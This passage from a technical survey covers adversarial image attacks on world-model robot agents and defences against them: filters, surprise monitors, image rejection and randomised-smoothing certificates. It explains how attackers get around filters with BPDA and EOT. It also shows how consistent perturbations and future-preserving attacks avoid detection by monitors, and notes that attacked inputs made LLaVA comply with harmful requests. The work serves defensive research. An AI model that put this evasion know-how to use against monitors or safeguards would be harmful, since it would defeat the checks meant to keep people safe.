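Of the two components, only the encoder processes every image before the agent uses it. Protecting the dynamics model can't stop a goal-image attack, because the encoded goal enters the planner's cost directly. It also can't correct a convincing false camera image, because an accurate model preserves a plausible false position. Training the dynamics model could still help against untargeted attacks, which may leave the latent state in a region that matches no real scene.

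For an agent that acts directly from a policy, protecting the policy is the least demanding option, because the latent state can change as long as the action stays right. TD-MPC2 also searches over rollouts, so its reward and value predictors would need the same protection. In Dreamer, a more stable value predictor would not protect a trained agent, which doesn't use that predictor to choose actions.

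### What the protection costs

The effect of this training on clean performance depends on what the network has to do. FARE lost 6 points of average classification accuracy when trained with perturbations of up to 2/255, and 12 points at 4/255. The smoothness penalty didn't lower the score in Pong and lowered it by about 5% in Bank Heist, but only against changes of one colour level. Adversarial World Modeling mostly improved clean planning, but it used latent perturbations, so this doesn't suggest that pixel-level training would preserve clean performance.

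Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Parthasarathy and colleagues used a single attack step, which doubles the number of backward passes. One pass through the point-maze data took 120 minutes with one step, 165 with two and 201 with three, and the extra steps didn't consistently improve planning. The comparison measured planning without attacks, so it doesn't show that one step is enough for robustness to pixel attacks.

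Training an anchored version of LeWorldModel's encoder also looks practical. When Bhosikar and colleagues attacked images in batches, 120 steps took about 0.06 seconds per image on one graphics card, so ten steps would take about 0.005 seconds. The Push-T recordings that Parthasarathy and colleagues used contain 18,500 episodes of 100 to 300 frames, so running ten attack steps on every frame once would take between three and eight hours. Anchored training doesn't slow the encoder at run time, whereas randomised smoothing has to process many noisy copies of each image.

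The least certain drawback is weak protection against attacks left out of training. Schlarmann and colleagues did find some protection against perturbations well above the size used in training. Under attack at 16/255, LLaVA complied with 15 of 40 harmful requests when it used FARE and 24 when it used the original encoder. With FARE and no attack, it complied with 13. At 64/255 the number with FARE rose to 23, and they warn that better attacks might do more. None of these experiments included a visible patch, so an encoder that resists an imperceptible 4/255 change across the image may still fail when a printed pattern covers one corner.

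## Filtering, monitoring and guarantees at run time

Someone who downloads a world model may be unable to retrain it, but can still add protection around it. An input filter alters each image before it reaches the encoder, to try to destroy any perturbation. A monitor leaves the image unchanged and raises an alarm when the image doesn't fit the model's predictions. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation smaller than a given size can change an action or push the return below a given level.

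A fair test of a filter or monitor needs an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of the defence. A perturbation computed for the encoder alone may fail only because the filter distorts its fine detail. The attacker might succeed by including the filter in the computation.

| Defence | Altered camera frames | Altered goal image | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Partial protection | Possible, but untested | Yes, on Dreamer-type agents |
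| Surprise score | Detects some attacks | No protection | No |
| Separate frame predictor | Detects attacks on Atari agents | No protection | No |
| Rejection of surprising images | Tested on sensor faults only | No protection as designed | No |
| Inspection of the imagined future | Detection rate unknown | No protection | In part, without a working monitor |
| Certificate from added noise | Covers very small changes | Possible, but untested | The proof covers every attack within its limit |

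### JPEG compression, median filtering and added noise

JPEG compression splits an image into small blocks and describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, rounding the fine ones most heavily. A median filter replaces each colour value with the median of nearby values, which removes isolated bright or dark pixels. Both can weaken a perturbation that varies sharply from pixel to pixel while keeping the larger shapes in the scene.

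Adding noise to an image doesn't remove the attacker's perturbation. If a feature depends linearly on the image, the noise averages out to zero and the attacker's shift keeps its full size. Noise can help only where the network's response is nonlinear enough for random changes to disrupt the perturbation's effect.

In ARB4WM, Zhang and colleagues tested these filters on eight tasks from MetaWorld and DMC. They measured the share of the lost performance that a filter restores:

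$$\text{Rec} = \frac{R_{\text{def}} - R_{\text{atk}}}{R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{atk}}}$$

Here $R_{\text{clean}}$ is the return without an attack, $R_{\text{atk}}$ the return under attack without a filter, and $R_{\text{def}}$ the return under attack with the filter. If an attack lowers the return from 900 to 300 and a filter raises it to 600, the recovery score is 0.5. A negative score means the filter lowered the return further.

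When the attacker ignored the filter, JPEG compression and median filtering recovered the most lost performance, though neither recovered all of it. Noise recovered less, and some of its recovery scores were negative. When the attacker took the filter into account, JPEG compression and median filtering lost more of their benefit than noise did.

Zhang and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the adaptive gap. In the example above, an adaptive attack that held the return to 360 would cut recovery to 0.1, so the gap would be 0.4. A small gap doesn't mean that a defence is good, since noise had one only because it offered little protection to begin with.

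The recovery score also becomes unstable when an attack does little harm. If an attack lowers the return from 900 to 890 and the filter's blurring lowers it by another 20, the score is −2. A few such cases can distort an average over many tasks and budgets.

Average recovery was highest on Plate Slide Back, in which a robot arm slides a plate, and lowest on Cartpole Balance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the plate, the table and the goal remain recognisable after compression or smoothing. Balancing depends on the exact angle of a thin pole and leaves little room for error. A median filter with a 3 × 3 window erases a line one pixel wide, because the line fills only three of the nine pixels in any window. The explanation is plausible but untested. Running the filtered agent without an attack would test it, since blurring alone should then lower the Cartpole return.

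These tests did not include visible patches. Filters that preserve large shapes would probably leave much of a patch's pattern intact.

### How an attacker allows for a filter

To attack through a filter $d$, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss $L(d(o))$ with respect to the original image $o$. This gradient is fairly easy to compute for a median filter, because each output value comes from one pixel in the window and the gradient passes to that pixel.

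JPEG compression is harder because of its rounding step. A tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker can run the real filter forwards and substitute a smooth function when computing the gradient. The simplest substitute treats the filter as if it returned its input unchanged:

$$\nabla_o L(d(o)) \approx \nabla_x L(x)\Big|_{x = d(o)}$$

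This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For a random filter, such as one that adds noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). The adaptive attacks in ARB4WM use approximations of these kinds.

Averaging over random draws slows an attack, which matters when the target is live camera frames. On LeWorldModel, Bhosikar and colleagues found that a short attack of 26 passes through the encoder misplaced the block in 70% of scenes, compared with 73% for the full 121 passes. The short attack took 0.1 seconds per image, and using 20 random draws per pass would raise that to about two seconds. That could be too slow for a moving robot, but an attacker altering a goal image before the episode would have enough time. Bhosikar and colleagues list smoothing and coarser colour levels as possible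 defences but did not test either.

### Comparing each frame with the model's prediction

A world model already predicts the next latent state, so a monitor can compare this prediction with what the encoder then reports. For LeWorldModel, the surprise score is the squared distance between the two:

$$s_{t+1} = \lVert P(z_t, a_t) - E(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Bhosikar and colleagues measured the score on 498 Push-T clips in which the attack moved the encoded block 17 pixels. They set the alarm threshold so that 5% of clean clips would trigger it.

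| Altered frames | Budget | Surprise, relative to clean | Clips flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2/255 | 23 times | 100% |
| One | 4/255 | 70 times | 100% |
| One | 8/255 | 116 times | 100% |
| All | 2/255 | 3.4 times | 44% |
| All | 4/255 | 5.4 times | 57% |
| All | 8/255 | 5.6 times | 59% |

The score detects isolated altered frames so well because the block appears to jump. When every frame shows the same false displacement, the model makes its prediction from a false state and compares it with another false state. Let $\Delta_t$ be the attack's shift of the latent state at time $t$, and $J_t$ the Jacobian of the dynamics model. For small shifts, the attack changes the difference inside the surprise score by about

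$$J_t \Delta_t - \Delta_{t+1}$$

If the attacker alters only frame $t+1$, $\Delta_t$ is zero and all of $\Delta_{t+1}$ adds to the difference. The two terms can largely cancel if the attacker alters both frames consistently. They may not cancel fully in Push-T, because the disc would seem to push the block without touching it, or to touch it without moving it.

Even at the higher detection rates, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare. If an attacker altered 100 of 10,000 clips at a budget of 4/255, the monitor would flag 57 of the altered clips and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so about one alarm in ten would be real.

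The attack did not account for the monitor, since its objective had no term for the surprise score. An attacker who also tried to keep surprise low would probably escape detection more often, so the detection rates of 44% to 59% are likely optimistic.

The monitor still makes a camera attack harder. In the planning experiments, the attacker altered only the frames that the planner encoded when it replanned. If the monitor also encoded the frames in between, each altered frame would stand out from its neighbors. The attacker would have to alter every frame from the first to avoid a sudden jump.

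Bhosikar and colleagues also tried using LeWorldModel's bell-curve training term as a monitor. It flagged 49% to 100% of clean batches with little motion and did not separate attacked images from ordinary variation between scenes.

Neither statistic protects the goal image, which LeWorldModel never predicts. Bhosikar and colleagues suggest checking whether the encoded goal is consistent with the first camera frame, but they did not test this. Such a check would be difficult against a targeted attack, which produces a latent state that closely resembles a real scene. If the goal is a stored file, a checksum would reveal changes made after the user saved it, but not earlier ones.

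### An earlier defence with a separate predictor

The idea of using predictions to detect attacks is older than these planners. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, added a frame predictor to agents that played five Atari games. The agents themselves had no world model. At each step, the defence worked as follows:

1. Predict the current frame from earlier frames and actions.
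2. Run the policy on both the predicted frame and the observed one.
3. Add up the differences between the two sets of action probabilities.
4. If the total exceeds a threshold, treat the observed frame as attacked and act on the predicted frame instead.

The defence compares actions, so a change in the image matters only if it affects what the agent does. It also gives the agent a way to act after an alarm. In tests, agents kept much of their score even when the attacker altered a large share of the frames. The action differences stayed high during attacks lasting 200 frames. Detection in Pong improved as the frame predictor became more accurate.

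The perturbation budget was 0.003, which is less than one colour level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Storing the altered frames as ordinary image files could have rounded away many of the changes, so the results may not carry over to budgets of several levels.

Lin and colleagues considered only attackers who did not know about the defence. They argued that an adaptive attacker would have to start several frames earlier to mislead the predictor, which might make the attack easier to notice. They also thought it would be difficult to make the predictor generate a frame that would itself fool the policy.

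Their defence benefits from using separate networks for the policy and the frame predictor, since a perturbation computed for the policy will not necessarily mislead the predictor. LeWorldModel's surprise score lacks this separation because the same encoder produces the planner's input, the latent state from which the prediction starts and the latent state used to check it. An attacker who controls the encoder's output therefore influences both the prediction and the state it is compared with.

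### Rejecting surprising images

A monitor's alarm has limited use unless the agent has a safe response. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) built responses for DreamerV3 agents in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*. Dreamer's natural surprise score is the divergence between the posterior and the prior, which ARB4WM's mismatch attack maximises.

For an agent with several sensors, the method searches for a subset of sensors that gives low surprise and ignores the rest. During training, sensors drop out at random so the agent learns to act without them. In the CARLA driving simulator, agents with this method stayed more reliable than the alternatives when up to five sensors failed and at least one remained intact.

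The method for a single sensor instead resets the world model's memory, uses the model to reconstruct the image, and takes the reconstruction error as the score. The agent rejects the image if this error is more than five standard deviations above the usual average, then acts on its own predicted state until it accepts an image again. In a four-lane driving task, this method gave the best results under noise, glare, blocked areas, brightness changes and colour distortion.

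Zollicoffer and colleagues also applied rejection to Cosmos, a video generation model. With 75% of the input distorted, rejection raised an overall video quality score from 0.755 to 0.810. This experiment did not test an agent's actions.

None of these experiments included calculated perturbations, and protection against them is probably weaker. Glare changes most of an image, whereas a 4/255 attack changes each colour value very little. Even if the attack made the model reconstruct a block in the wrong place, the mistake would cover only a small area and might not raise the average error enough to be detected. If the agent has several sensors, an attacker could make it prefer one of them by making that sensor's readings closely match the model's prediction.

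ARB4WM offers indirect evidence that an attack can do harm without causing high surprise. The mismatch attack was rarely the strongest, so an attacker could use another objective with little loss of effectiveness. But Zhang and colleagues did not report how much surprise the other attacks caused, so a monitor might still detect some of them.

An attacker could also exploit rejection by making every image look faulty. The agent would then have to rely on its predictions, which drift further from reality the longer it does so. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that an agent could respond cautiously, for example by pulling over. That limits the danger but still lets the attacker stop the task.

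The reconstruction check has one advantage for planners with a goal image, because it needs no earlier frame. If an attack makes the encoder misplace the block, a reconstruction of the encoded goal should also show the block in the wrong place. Comparing the reconstruction with the original image region by region might reveal the mismatch. LeWorldModel's design doesn't include an image decoder, so a user would have to train one.

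### Checking actions against an imagined future

World-action models predict a future alongside the robot's actions, so a monitor could inspect that future and stop the robot if it looks unsafe. *BadWAM*, published in July 2026, argues that this check can fail because the actions may not match the predicted future.

The study compares two attacks on the camera images. One changes the robot's actions as much as possible, while the other also tries to keep the predicted future close to what the model predicts from the clean images. Both query the model without using its weights. The attack budget was 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 8 colour levels.

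The table gives success rates on 40 LIBERO tasks and 50 RoboTwin tasks, with 20 trials each. The joint model predicts actions and future images together, and the sequential model predicts the future first and derives the actions from it.

| Benchmark | Model | Clean | Random noise | Action attack | Future-preserving attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | Joint | 98.1% | 71.0% | 61.5% | 63.0% |
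| LIBERO | Sequential | 98.4% | 75.2% | 66.1% | 67.0% |
| RoboTwin | Joint | 93.3% | – | 86.0% | 87.0% |
| RoboTwin | Sequential | 92.9% | – | 75.4% | 76.5% |

Preserving the predicted future weakened the attack by at most 1.5 percentage points. But these models are already sensitive to random noise. On LIBERO, random noise with the same perturbation budget caused about three quarters of the drop in success that the future-preserving attack caused. The attack lowered success by only 8 points more than the noise did.

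The evidence that the attack is stealthy is more limited. Among attacks of similar strength, the future-preserving attack reduced the average change in the predicted future from 14.01 to 13.04, or 7%. The change was smaller on 39 of the 40 LIBERO tasks. This comparison used a stronger preservation setting than the one used for the success rates in the table. In separate transfer tests, attacks computed directly on the two models produced average changes of 14.18 and 14.24.

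*BadWAM* does not report how much the predicted future changes under random noise, so it is hard to judge whether a monitor would treat a change of 13.04 as normal. Under the future-preserving attack, failed episodes tended to have larger changes in action than successful ones, but the changes in the predicted future overlapped. It would therefore be hard for a monitor to predict which episodes would fail from the size of the change in the predicted future alone. The study did not test a monitor, so it provides no detection rate.

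Planners such as LeWorldModel compute each rollout from the candidate actions, so the rollout and the actions can't mismatch in quite the same way. But if an attacker alters the goal image, the two can match and still lead to the wrong place, so the round-trip check of Tian and colleagues would probably miss the attack.

### Randomised smoothing

Certificates avoid the contest between new monitors and new attacks by covering every perturbation up to a stated size. For large networks, the usual method is randomised smoothing. It adds Gaussian noise $\xi$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image, runs the classifier $f$ on each and returns the most frequent label:

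$$g(o) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big(f(o + \xi) = c\big)$$

If the most frequent label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below $r$ can change the result:

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the certified radius $r$ is $1.28\sigma$. The guarantee works because a small change to the image leaves the distributions of noisy copies before and after the change mostly overlapping, so the vote can't change much.

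Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight version of this guarantee. Their ImageNet classifier was both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images. This radius limits the perturbation's Euclidean length, whereas the attacks on LeWorldModel limit the change to each colour value separately. On a 224 × 224 colour image, changing every value by a third of a colour level (1/255) produces a perturbation of length 0.5. A 4/255 attack can reach a length of 6.1, about twelve times the certified radius.

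*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that other noise distributions can certify differently shaped sets of perturbations. It also describes evidence of an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed models. More noise increases the certified radius but obscures more of the image.

Computing time is another obstacle, and *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls it the method's main weakness. Encoding 1,000 noisy images with LeWorldModel would take under half a second, judging by the timings of Bhosikar and colleagues. Repeating the whole planning search 1,000 times would take up to 15 minutes with LeWorldModel and almost 15 hours with DINO-WM, which needs 53 seconds per plan.

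### What certificates for policies promise

For an agent that acts repeatedly, a certificate can guarantee that one action will stay the same or that the return over an episode will stay above a lower bound. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) developed both kinds in *CROP* for agents that estimate the value of each action in a finite set and choose among them on that basis.

They average each estimated value over noisy copies of the observation. After rescaling these averages so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1, the certified radius for the current action is

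$$r_t = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(\tilde Q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(\tilde Q_2)\big)$$

where $\tilde Q_1$ is the value of the best action and $\tilde Q_2$ that of the runner-up. With values of 0.7 and 0.5, the radius is $0.26\sigma$. More noise makes the values less sensitive to the image but also brings them closer together, so the best $\sigma$ depends on the task.

Wu and colleagues evaluated nine existing training methods on two Atari games, a driving task and CartPole. In Pong, the certified radius rose and fell in a regular cycle during play. Their lower bounds on return were often close to the returns under actual attacks. The guarantees depend on a finite number of noise samples, so they hold with a chosen confidence level. The method does not directly apply to robot planners that choose from a continuous range of actions.

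A guarantee for each action can fail as soon as one action changes, even if the change is harmless. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, therefore certified the total reward directly. Their agent adds fresh noise to each observation before acting on it. The attacker may spread a total budget $B$ over the episode in any way:

$$\sqrt{\sum_t \lVert \delta_t \rVert_2^2} \le B$$

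Suppose that the noisy agent reaches a certain return with probability $p$ when nobody attacks it. Under any permitted attack, it still reaches that return with probability at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the inverse of $\Phi^{-1}$ and converts standard deviations back into probabilities. If $p$ is 0.95, the guaranteed probability is 0.74 for $B = \sigma$ and 0.36 for $B = 2\sigma$. The proof allows the attacker to adapt each perturbation to everything that has happened so far, including the noise the agent added earlier. In Pong and CartPole, the guaranteed average return exceeded the return that undefended agents achieved under a practical attack. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) offers another way to calculate a floor on the average return, using optimisation.

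The theorem of Kumar and colleagues makes no assumptions about how the agent works inside, so in principle it could cover an entire latent planner, including Dreamer's memory or a CEM search. It could also cover the goal image if that image is treated as part of the first observation. The agent needs only one noisy copy of each image at run time, because the user estimates $p$ in advance from many complete episodes.

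Uniform noise of up to 8 colour levels, which has a standard deviation of about 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, left LeWorldModel's success rate unchanged. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ would probably be tolerable too. But altering a single goal image by up to 4/255 per pixel value can give the change an L2 norm of 6.1, about 320 times $\sigma$, which makes the guaranteed probability effectively zero. Training the planner on noisy images could raise the tolerable noise, but not by nearly enough to close this gap.

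### From a bounded latent state to a reliable plan

No published certificate appears to have been designed for planners that search over latent rollouts. A natural approach would be to certify the encoder alone, by proving that no permitted perturbation can move its output by more than $r$:

$$\lVert E(o+\delta) - E(o) \rVert \le r$$

This doesn't guarantee that the planner will choose the same actions. If an attacker alters the goal image, the distance between any rollout's end state and the encoded goal can rise or fall by up to $r$. By the earlier margin rule, the best plan is then certain to remain best only if its distance is smaller than every other plan's by more than $2r$.

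In the earlier example with two plans, A ended 0.22 from the goal and B ended 1.20 away, a lead of 0.98. A bound of $r = 0.4$ guarantees that the planner still chooses A, but $r = 0.6$ does not. If the attack is on the camera image, the guarantee requires a larger lead because the error passes through the dynamics model. For a model with Lipschitz constant $L$ and a rollout of $H$ steps, the required lead is $2L^H r$. With $L = 1.2$ and five steps, this is about $5r$.

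CEM searches a continuous range of actions, so there will usually be slightly different plans with almost the same cost. The lead is then close to zero, and no useful bound on the encoder can guarantee an identical action. A more realistic certificate would limit how much worse the chosen plan can be. Let $p_1$ be the end state of the best plan for the true goal $z_g$, and $p_j$ the end state of the plan chosen for the altered goal $z'_g$. If the search finds a plan at least as close to the altered goal as $p_1$ is, then

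$$\lVert p_j - z_g \rVert \le \lVert p_j - z'_g \rVert + r \le \lVert p_1 - z'_g \rVert + r \le \lVert p_1 - z_g \rVert + 2r$$

The chosen plan therefore ends at most $2r$ further from the true encoded goal than the best plan does. CEM may not meet the condition on the search, because it draws different samples when the costs change and may miss a good plan. The bound applies to predicted end states, so a guarantee about the real robot would also need a separate bound on the dynamics model's errors.

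Even this weaker guarantee is useful only if $r$ is small. The one-level attack on LeWorldModel shifts the latent state by 6.4 units, so any correct certificate for the published encoder must have an $r$ of at least 6.4 at that budget. The allowance of $2r$ is then at least 12.8 units, which can be enough to put the block in a different place. A useful guarantee would require a less sensitive encoder, perhaps one produced by adversarial training.
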